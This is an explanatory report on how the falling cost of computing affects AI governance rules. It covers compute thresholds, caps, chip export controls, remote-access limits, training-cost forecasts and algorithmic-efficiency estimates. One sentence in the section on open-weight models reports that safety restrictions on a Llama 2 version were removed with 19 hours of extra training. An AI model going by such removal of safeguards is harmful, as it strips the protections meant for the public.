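# How the Changing Cost of Computing Affects Rules That Limit Access to Advanced AI Models

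## What do rules on AI computing restrict, and why do costs matter?

Rules on AI computing are laws and policies that control advanced artificial intelligence through the computing power it requires. Some place duties on any company that uses more than a set amount of computing to create a model. Others block a rival country from getting the necessary chips or renting time on them. A related group limits who may use a finished model. These rules mainly target frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

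Computing is convenient to regulate because officials can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both properties among the reasons for basing verification on computing. Few companies have much of it largely because it is expensive, so the reach of these rules depends on prices, which keep changing.

### Chips, operations and dollars

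An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts its training data well, and the whole process is called a training run. Developers train models on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), working in parallel in a data centre.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the measure of speed that chip makers use to rate their products. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Training compute totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of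 ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

The total computation used to train a model depends on the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed it actually delivers, and the running time. The Allen Institute for AI has published enough about its Olmo 3 model for a worked example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that about 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That comes to 1,024 × 56 × 24, or about 1.38 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.75 million at the $2 hourly price they use.

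For the FLOP, start from the H100's peak speed, which *It's All Training* (2026) gives as 989.4 trillion FLOP/s. No chip sustains its peak, since it spends part of its time waiting for memory and for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction it achieves, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. At 40%:

1.38 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989.4 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

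On these assumptions, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in some American state laws, would cost about $140 million.

The result is too high for Olmo 3 itself because the 56 days include crashes, evaluations and repeated rounds of fine-tuning (further training that shapes the model's behaviour), and only half the cluster was running for the first nine and a half days. Compute can also be estimated from the model's design. A model of this type needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. With 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, that gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main phase of training, a little over half the other figure. The European Commission (2025) sets out both a hardware-based and an architecture-based method in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, so the choice between them matters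 for developers near a legal threshold. Utilisation alone can shift an estimate by a factor of two. For example, *EngGPT2* (2026), which makes the same conversion to establish its developers' position under EU law, reports an average of around 21% for the longest phase of training.

Inference means running a finished model, and the computing this takes is called inference compute. Producing a single answer takes far less computing than a training run. But a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and over time its inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

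### The final run and the full cost of development

The $2.75 million for Olmo 3 mostly covers one training run, using a recipe the institute had already worked out. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar figure for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by $2 per hour to get $5.576 million, which excludes earlier research and experiments. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used the model's size and training data to estimate that the run took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The $5.576 million looks sound as the price of the final training run, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent on the work leading up to it.

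*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that all the computing used to develop a model, including experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, is 1.2 to 4 times the amount used in the final training run. The range is wide because the evidence is limited to a few models whose developers disclosed something about their experiments, plus general information on Meta's infrastructure. *It's All Training* reports a ratio within this range for a later, smaller project to generate synthetic training data, which used 16,044 GPU-hours in total, 2.6 times the 6,145 used for the final dataset. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

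The cost of a model also depends on whether it includes the full price of the chips. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues give $40 million for the final run, $90 million for the hardware over the whole of development, and $800 million to buy the chips and the equipment around them. The two smaller figures are amortised, meaning they count only the value that the hardware lost while in use, though the $40 million also includes electricity. Hardware keeps most of its value over a run of a few months, so these figures are far below the purchase price. A company deciding whether a model will be profitable needs an amortised cost, but a newcomer that must own a cluster to train a model faces the $800 million unless it can rent. This is one reason why rules on renting matter.

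Laws and published estimates differ in what they count as training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase on a broad dataset, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also describes which activities to count as an open question. The same model can therefore be below a threshold under one method and above it under another. No count of FLOP includes salaries, and a developer who can read about what worked for the leader probably saves a good part of the spending on both salaries and experiments.

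### Two identities

Two short equations connect money to what a model can do. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, builds his projections on them:

compute = spending × hardware price-performance

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplying it by spending gives a speed, not a total amount of compute, so Scharre writes the equations in terms of changes and holds the length of a run and the utilisation constant. If a developer spends three times as much as before on chips that deliver 1.4 times as much speed per dollar, its compute rises by a factor of 4.2.

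Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If better methods halve that requirement, the 4.2-fold increase has the same effect as an 8.4-fold increase with the old methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers DeepSeek-V3 as an example. The model took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train and is at least comparable to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million GPU-hours on better chips. The comparison is rough, since GPU-hours are not FLOP and some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but the elevenfold gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

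The equations matter for policy because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. A model may fail at arithmetic through several increases in scale and then succeed, so compute predicts a model's general ability better than any particular skill. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that, besides compute, large training runs need enough data and engineers who know how to keep thousands of chips working together.

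### Five kinds of restriction

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties such as reporting or testing apply. Developers may still train models above the threshold. Legislators use it to identify models that might be dangerous, ideally before training has finished, without imposing these duties on universities and small firms. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, reports that the thresholds now in law are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York.

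A compute cap uses the same measure but forbids training above a set amount. It would apply to every developer, including the richest, and its purpose is to keep anyone from building a model beyond a certain level. A cap needs stricter verification than a reporting threshold, because a developer who evades it has built a model it was meant to prevent, rather than just avoiding some tests and paperwork.

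Chip export controls apply to sellers. Since October 2022, the United States has prohibited exports to China of the most advanced GPUs for machine learning, including those made outside the United States, and it also restricts chip-making equipment. Scharre describes the aim as keeping Chinese firms from conducting large training runs. Those firms can still train on older chips, but at a higher price. The cost penalty is the factor by which training costs more for a developer without access to newer chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, has since loosened some of them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

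Some rules limit remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre, often abroad, instead of owning the chips. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), changes that for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip suppliers and data centre operators anywhere in the world need a licence if a data centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*,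 2026). This is about 760 H100s, a smaller cluster than the one that trained Olmo 3. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop firms from getting round the existing chip controls through third countries.

Some limits restrict access to models that have already been trained. Developers set many of these themselves by keeping a model's weights secret and letting customers send it requests over the internet. Sometimes they also restrict who can use a model. Sexton notes that Anthropic and OpenAI offered their latest models only to selected organisations in spring 2026 because of the models' skill at cyberattacks. Governments can also impose limits on developers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* summarises a US rule of January 2025 that put export controls on the weights of closed models. The government has since withdrawn that rule. Such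 limits are meant to prevent misuse and theft, and to stop others from getting a trained model without paying to train it.

The two main ways to avoid the cost of training an advanced model from scratch are to use an open-weight model and to use distillation. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall it. Its safeguards also don't last long after release. Scharre cites a version of Meta's Llama 2 from which someone removed the restrictions with 19 hours of extra training. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so a developer that keeps its weights private but sells access to its model still gives others outputs they can train on.

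### Dearer at the frontier, cheaper behind it

Spending on the largest training runs has risen steeply, while better chips and methods reduce the cost of matching any existing model. Pilz and colleagues show how both can happen at once. They describe performance as *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ turns money into computing operations, and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. Both functions improve with time, so a fixed level of performance needs less money each year, which they call the access effect. A fixed budget also yields more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the largest budgets too.

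Suppose that, at the prices from Olmo 3, some worrying capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or $140 million, today, and that legislators set a threshold there. Some years later, better methods have cut the computation required to a tenth, and chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar. The capability now takes 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $7 million, while the leading developer has moved on to 10²⁷ FLOP, at a cost of $700 million. The threshold still covers the leader and perhaps a few others near it. It no longer covers developers who only want to reproduce the capability that worried legislators, and there may be many more of them than before.

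Falling costs affect the five restrictions differently. Thresholds and caps count operations, so cheaper chips allow more developers to afford to reach them but do not change what they permit. Better algorithms allow developers to train more capable models with the same number of operations. Export controls and limits on remote access raise the price of computing in particular countries but do not restrict access to published methods. Neither kind of restriction has much effect where open-weight models are good enough, because users can download them without paying for their training. Scharre argued in 2024 that access to state-of-the-art open models negated the effect of chip controls on Chinese labs.

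A restriction is still useful after costs have fallen, because it can delay the spread of a capability. If a capability takes three years instead of one year to reach a hundred developers, there is more time to test it and prepare defences. The usual measure of this delay is the capability lag, the time between the first model to reach a capability and a given follower's first model to reach it. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to encounter dangerous capabilities first in most cases, and conclude that overseeing those investors can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

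## How fast is the cost of training the most advanced models rising?

The cost of the largest training runs partly determines how many developers can build the most advanced models. Researchers have tried to forecast that cost since 2018, and some of the early forecasts were far too high.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2023

The main forecasts Scharre reviews started from a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI. They found that the compute used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months.

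The same year, Ryan Carey combined a similar doubling time for computing use (3.5 months) with the assumption that hardware becomes ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. Together, these imply that the cost of the largest run rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from a cost of $10 million in 2018 and assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion. The trend would reach that limit in 2021 or 2022. A couple of years later, it would reach the limit for governments, which Carey set at $200 billion based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Even hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would extend the trend by only three or four years.

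Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise in 2022 with the 3.4-month doubling time. They found that by June 2026, or May 2027 at the latest, the largest training run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year.

In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra took more account of what someone might be willing to pay. She expected training costs of $300 million to $1 billion by 2025 and thought technology companies could spend hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2040 if the returns justified it, a doubling about every two years. She put the long-run ceiling at about 1% of a major country's GDP. Ben Cottier's 2023 forecast, based on newer measurements, was close to hers, with costs doubling every 18 months and passing $200 billion by 2040.

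The fast forecasts were already far too high by 2020. Carey's rates imply that the most expensive training run that year would have cost roughly $270 million to $660 million, but Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year, cost $1.65 million to $4.6 million. The forecasts assumed that compute would double every 3.4 months. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues measured 98 models and found that training compute had doubled every six months since 2010, and only every ten months for the largest models since late 2015. Over eight years, a 3.4-month doubling time multiplies compute by about 300 million, while a ten-month doubling time multiplies it by about 800. The faster rate came from a period when budgets were probably small enough to multiply easily.

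Carey, like Lohn and Musser, used the impossible dates to argue that growth had to slow, and all three were right. None of them expected anyone to spend all of US GDP on a model.

### Scharre's projection

Few developers publish what they spend, so Scharre derived the growth of costs from two other trends. Compute for the largest models had been doubling every 7.0 months, and hardware price-performance every 2.1 years, or 25.2 months. Cost is compute divided by price-performance, so the number of doublings per month can simply be subtracted:

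1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7

The cost of training the most advanced models doubles every 9.7 months, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months. The projection starts from GPT-4, which finished training in 2022 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million to train. The projected cost of a frontier run is about $280 million in 2024, $1.5 billion in 2026 and $50 billion in 2030.

An error in the growth rate matters much more than an error in the starting cost, because it compounds, while doubling the starting cost only doubles every later figure. The two ends of Scharre's interval give about $600 million and $4.8 billion for 2026, an eightfold difference after four years.

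Scharre also doubted that costs could keep doubling at the same pace until they reached a limit. In a second, tapered version, the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year, a figure he calls arbitrary. Costs double every 17 months by the time a training run costs $1 billion, around 2027, and every 26 months by the time one costs $10 billion, around 2033. Frontier models reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in 2028 without the taper and in 2030 with it. The difference is only two years because chips keep improving in the meantime. If price-performance also stalls around 2031, the figure for 2030 is still about 900 times.

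Scharre's taper assumes that large companies could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year on training, based on budgets such as Meta's $32 billion of capital spending in 2022. That ceiling already looks low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, although that figure includes uses other than training.

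### The record up to 2025

In 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues checked the trend by estimating each model's training cost from the type and number of chips, the length of the run and the energy used, rather than by subtracting one growth rate from another. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the results, reports that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. At that rate, costs double every nine and a half months, almost exactly as Scharre found. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a slightly higher rate for the largest models.

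The latest figures are higher again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, reports that since 2020 training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so costs double in under seven months. These rates are consistent with the 49% annual rise in chip performance per dollar since 2023, because fivefold growth in compute divided by 1.49 gives 3.4-fold growth in costs.

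The largest individual runs have grown more slowly than this. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute after about three years, or a little under threefold growth a year. Scharre's constant-growth projection would have put the largest 2025 run at about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as the typical large model of its time, so part of the fivefold trend is probably other developers catching up with it. At the price from the Olmo 3 example, Grok 4's compute would cost about $700 million, which is within Cotra's range for 2025.

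Each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training follows pre-training, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding and the developer's software rewards success.

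Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures in December 2026 that help to explain the choice, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pre-training loss (the error in predicting text after the first phase), at 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning had therefore raised the score more than a bigger pre-training run did. The gap is wide, although Kaplan had reason to pick striking examples because he was arguing against a proposal to cap pre-training loss.

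### Two figures for 2026

There is little public evidence on the newest models. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and developers generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons.

Outsiders can still estimate training compute from the hardware. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. It starts from 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 H100s. With 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, these chips have a combined peak of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Three months at 40% utilisation then gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This calculation shows what a company with that much hardware could do, but not whether Anthropic ran such a cluster for three months on one model.

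EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, associated leading models with a similar figure, roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, in remarks on 30 November. The article gives no source or calculation for the number.

Four days later, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute is used to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for many of the recent gains in AI capability. Kaplan made the same claim that day.

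| Figure for training compute | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre, constant growth, 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 7.0-month doubling from GPT-4 |
| Scharre, tapered growth, 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | Slowing cost growth, improving chips |
| Sacks, leading models | about 10²⁷ | None given |
| Grok 4, largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| McCandlish, most Claude models of 2026 | below 10²⁶ | Statement by the developer |

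(The two figures for Scharre come from applying his growth rates to 2026.)

Both men were arguing about where to set a legal threshold. A high figure for frontier training compute helps Sacks present the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as too low, while a low figure supports McCandlish's case that 10²⁶ would miss capable models. McCandlish is better placed to know, at least about Anthropic, and his claim matches the company's earlier account. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. But no one outside Anthropic has published a check of McCandlish's 2026 claim.

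Both statements can be true. A claim about "most" models allows for a few above 10²⁶, which could include the largest. Sacks may also have had other companies in mind. McCandlish said he could not see rivals' data, though he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently than they did.

Differences in accounting could explain more of the gap. Cottier and colleagues estimate that including experiments can raise a model's total by a factor of up to four, and some counts leave out reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A developer that uses a large unreleased model to help train a smaller one must also decide whether to count the large model's compute in the smaller one's total. Outsiders who estimate compute from hardware can get the number format wrong. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so assuming 8-bit training when the developer used 16-bit gives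 double the true number. A factor of four for experiments and two for number format makes eight, close to the tenfold difference between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. But that takes the extreme value in each case, and some Claude models were well below 10²⁶, so accounting alone probably does not explain the whole gap.

If McCandlish is right, the final training run for a typical 2026 Claude model cost less than about $140 million at Olmo 3 prices, a tenth of what Scharre projected for a frontier run that year. But Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute, including the cost of serving customers, would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The cost of a single run has therefore become a poor measure of what it costs to stay at the frontier.

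### What could stop the rise

Developers already have enough chips for training runs larger than today's 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If its owner devoted the whole site to one run for three months at 40% utilisation, the run would use about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers with this much hardware can choose to use it for experiments and for serving customers instead.

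Further growth is harder, and capital may be the first constraint. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. This investment already uses most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry because their combined share of the world's working AI compute has been small, about 15–20% at the end of 2025. If that share started at 20%, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as total production, and fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

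Developers can increase spending faster than they can add power and build data centres. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and a new gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, predicted that land, energy rules and building time would hold developers back. GPT-5 was smaller than the trend suggested, but this was apparently because OpenAI had found a better use for its compute.

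Chip production is still rising quickly, though less so than before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that new computing capacity has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Demand has grown faster than supply, and hourly GPU rental prices rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. Renters therefore paid more per FLOP, even as new chips offered more performance per dollar. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and only a handful of companies make, could further limit the supply of finished chips even where factories and power are available.

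Longer training runs have also increased compute. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the increase in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods and finish at about the same time. On current trends, training runs for the leading models would reach nine months around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

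Scharre names two more constraints that he did not model. Developers may run short of good training data, and connecting 100,000 chips into one working cluster may be harder than paying for them. A company may also choose to delay training. The Russian-language site InfoCity reports in *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its safety and control systems.

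### Does cost alone keep the frontier to a few firms?

Scharre expected rising costs to limit frontier development to a handful of rich companies, and in the extreme case to the United States, China and the European Union. Few companies lead the field. Sacks argued in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly, based on market share, revenue growth and model capability (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his post). That claim suited his argument that the two could slow down without government permission. Others would add Google.

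But the leaders have less computing power than some other companies. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and Meta about 2.3 million. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million and Anthropic perhaps one million. Google and Meta need much of their computing power to serve cloud customers and recommend content, so their AI labs may have had no more than OpenAI. Even so, either company could have paid for a larger training run than any Anthropic describes.

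Knowledge of what to train is harder to buy. If a run of less than 10²⁶ FLOP can produce a leading model, hundreds of companies could afford one, but most would not know how to make it work. Finding out takes skilled engineers and many experiments, and Scharre notes that a shortage of such people can shut out a developer that has enough money, data and chips. Revenue from successful models also helps developers pay for the next round of training. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which allowed it to rent more computing power. Some of that computing power came from xAI, the developer of Grok 4, which agreed to lease Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

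## How fast does the cost of reaching a given capability fall?

The cost of matching an existing model falls because newer chips do more computing per dollar, and because better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Researchers measure these two causes separately.

### Cheaper chips

Chip makers publish the speed of their products, so researchers can track speed per dollar by release date. Scharre relies on work by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, who studied nearly 2,000 GPUs and 47 chips used for machine learning. They found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years for GPUs in general and every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. A doubling time of 2.1 years means that speed per dollar is multiplied by about 1.4 each year.

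Other estimates are close to this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year over six decades, and Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023 is almost the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 1.3 times a year for how much hardware contributes to the falling price of running models. Over five years, the difference between 1.3 and 1.5 is only a factor of two.

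Prices do not always follow the trend. GPU rental prices, for example, rose in early 2026. The trend may also end. Scharre cites a physics-based forecast that GPU performance will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, when transistors approach the size of a single silicon atom. Better packaging and more specialised chips could prolong the trend.

### Scharre's calculation

For algorithms, Scharre assumes that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. Combining this with the 2.1-year (25.2-month) doubling time for hardware gives the annual fall in cost:

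2^(12/8.4) × 2^(12/25.2) ≈ 2.7 × 1.4 ≈ 3.7

At this rate, the cost of reaching a given capability halves every 6.3 months. Scharre estimates that GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022. Matching it would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. He projects that a frontier model will cost $1.5 billion in 2026, and matching that model would cost $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031.

Scharre summarises this as a thousandfold fall in five years. At his rates, the cost falls about 740-fold in that time and takes another three months to reach a thousandth of the original. This rounding matters much less than the uncertainty in the rates. His 95% interval for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency runs from 5.3 to 13 months. Matching GPT-4 in 2026 costs about $1.5 million if algorithms and hardware both improve at the slow ends of their intervals, and about $17,000 if both improve at the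 fast ends.

Algorithms account for three of every four halvings in this calculation. A developer limited to 2022 chips by export controls could still match GPT-4 for about $950,000 in 2026. This assumes the developer can learn the better methods. Scharre noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to withhold details of their most advanced models. He expected open-source developers to keep improving algorithms on smaller models, and some of the leading companies' methods to leak.

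### Measuring better methods

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by comparing how much compute it took to train models of equal capability. They need each model's release date, an estimate of its training compute, and a test that stays informative for years. Good data is scarce because developers often keep their training compute secret and new models soon get nearly full marks on most tests.

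The early studies looked at image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the level of performance chosen. New algorithms seem to add little when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute, but they seem to explain nearly all the progress when the target is so hard that old methods might need almost unlimited compute.

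Scharre's 8.4 months comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard dataset. They began with a scaling law, here in simplified form:

prediction error = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers treat a newer model as if it had more parameters and data than it really has, with N and D each growing by a fixed percentage a year. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates together give the growth in effective compute. After testing about 90 versions of this statistical model, they found that the compute required for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.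 Most people round this to a threefold fall each year.

The estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay whose author also worked on the 2024 study, calls this assumption "clearly false". The essay cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth could be up to nine times slower.

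A later study replaced text prediction with practical tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single capability scale. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share the same training recipe. Only three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

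That result depends heavily on which Llama family is used to get k. Using Llama 2 gives a fourfold fall and using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall, while the full range runs from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to leave it out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, uses a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper, scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. Across levels, the median fall in the compute required was 16-fold a year. A mean weighted towards the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

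The table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The costs use the prices from the Olmo 3 example and assume that chips do not improve.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute | Compute needed after three years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $7 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | $660,000 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2 × 10²² FLOP | $35,000 |
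| MIRI, weighted mean | 60-fold | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $660 |

### Why the estimates differ

Unlike the other two studies, Scher measured how quickly followers can reproduce a capability once someone has demonstrated it. Followers can train on the first model's outputs (distillation) and copy whatever its developer has published. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because they wanted to measure how much each model gained from its own final training run. Their approach suits forecasts of the frontier, where the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Scher's is the right measure for rules meant to keep an existing capability from spreading, because real followers use distillation.

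Scher's median of 16 and weighted mean of 60 are less convincing than his definition. If the first model to reach a capability level used more compute than it needed, the next model to reach that level makes algorithms seem to have improved faster than they did. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to score 45 on the index. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. The fitted trend at that level has the required compute falling 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the full post, a critic said that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

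The longest series are more useful. Only three levels have more than two years of data, and they show annual falls of about 9, 11 and 16-fold. All three series start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, far above the lower two levels, so its large training run exaggerates the later savings at those levels. The remaining series, for models scoring at least 20, falls 8.6-fold a year, about three times the rate Scharre assumed and about half Scher's median.

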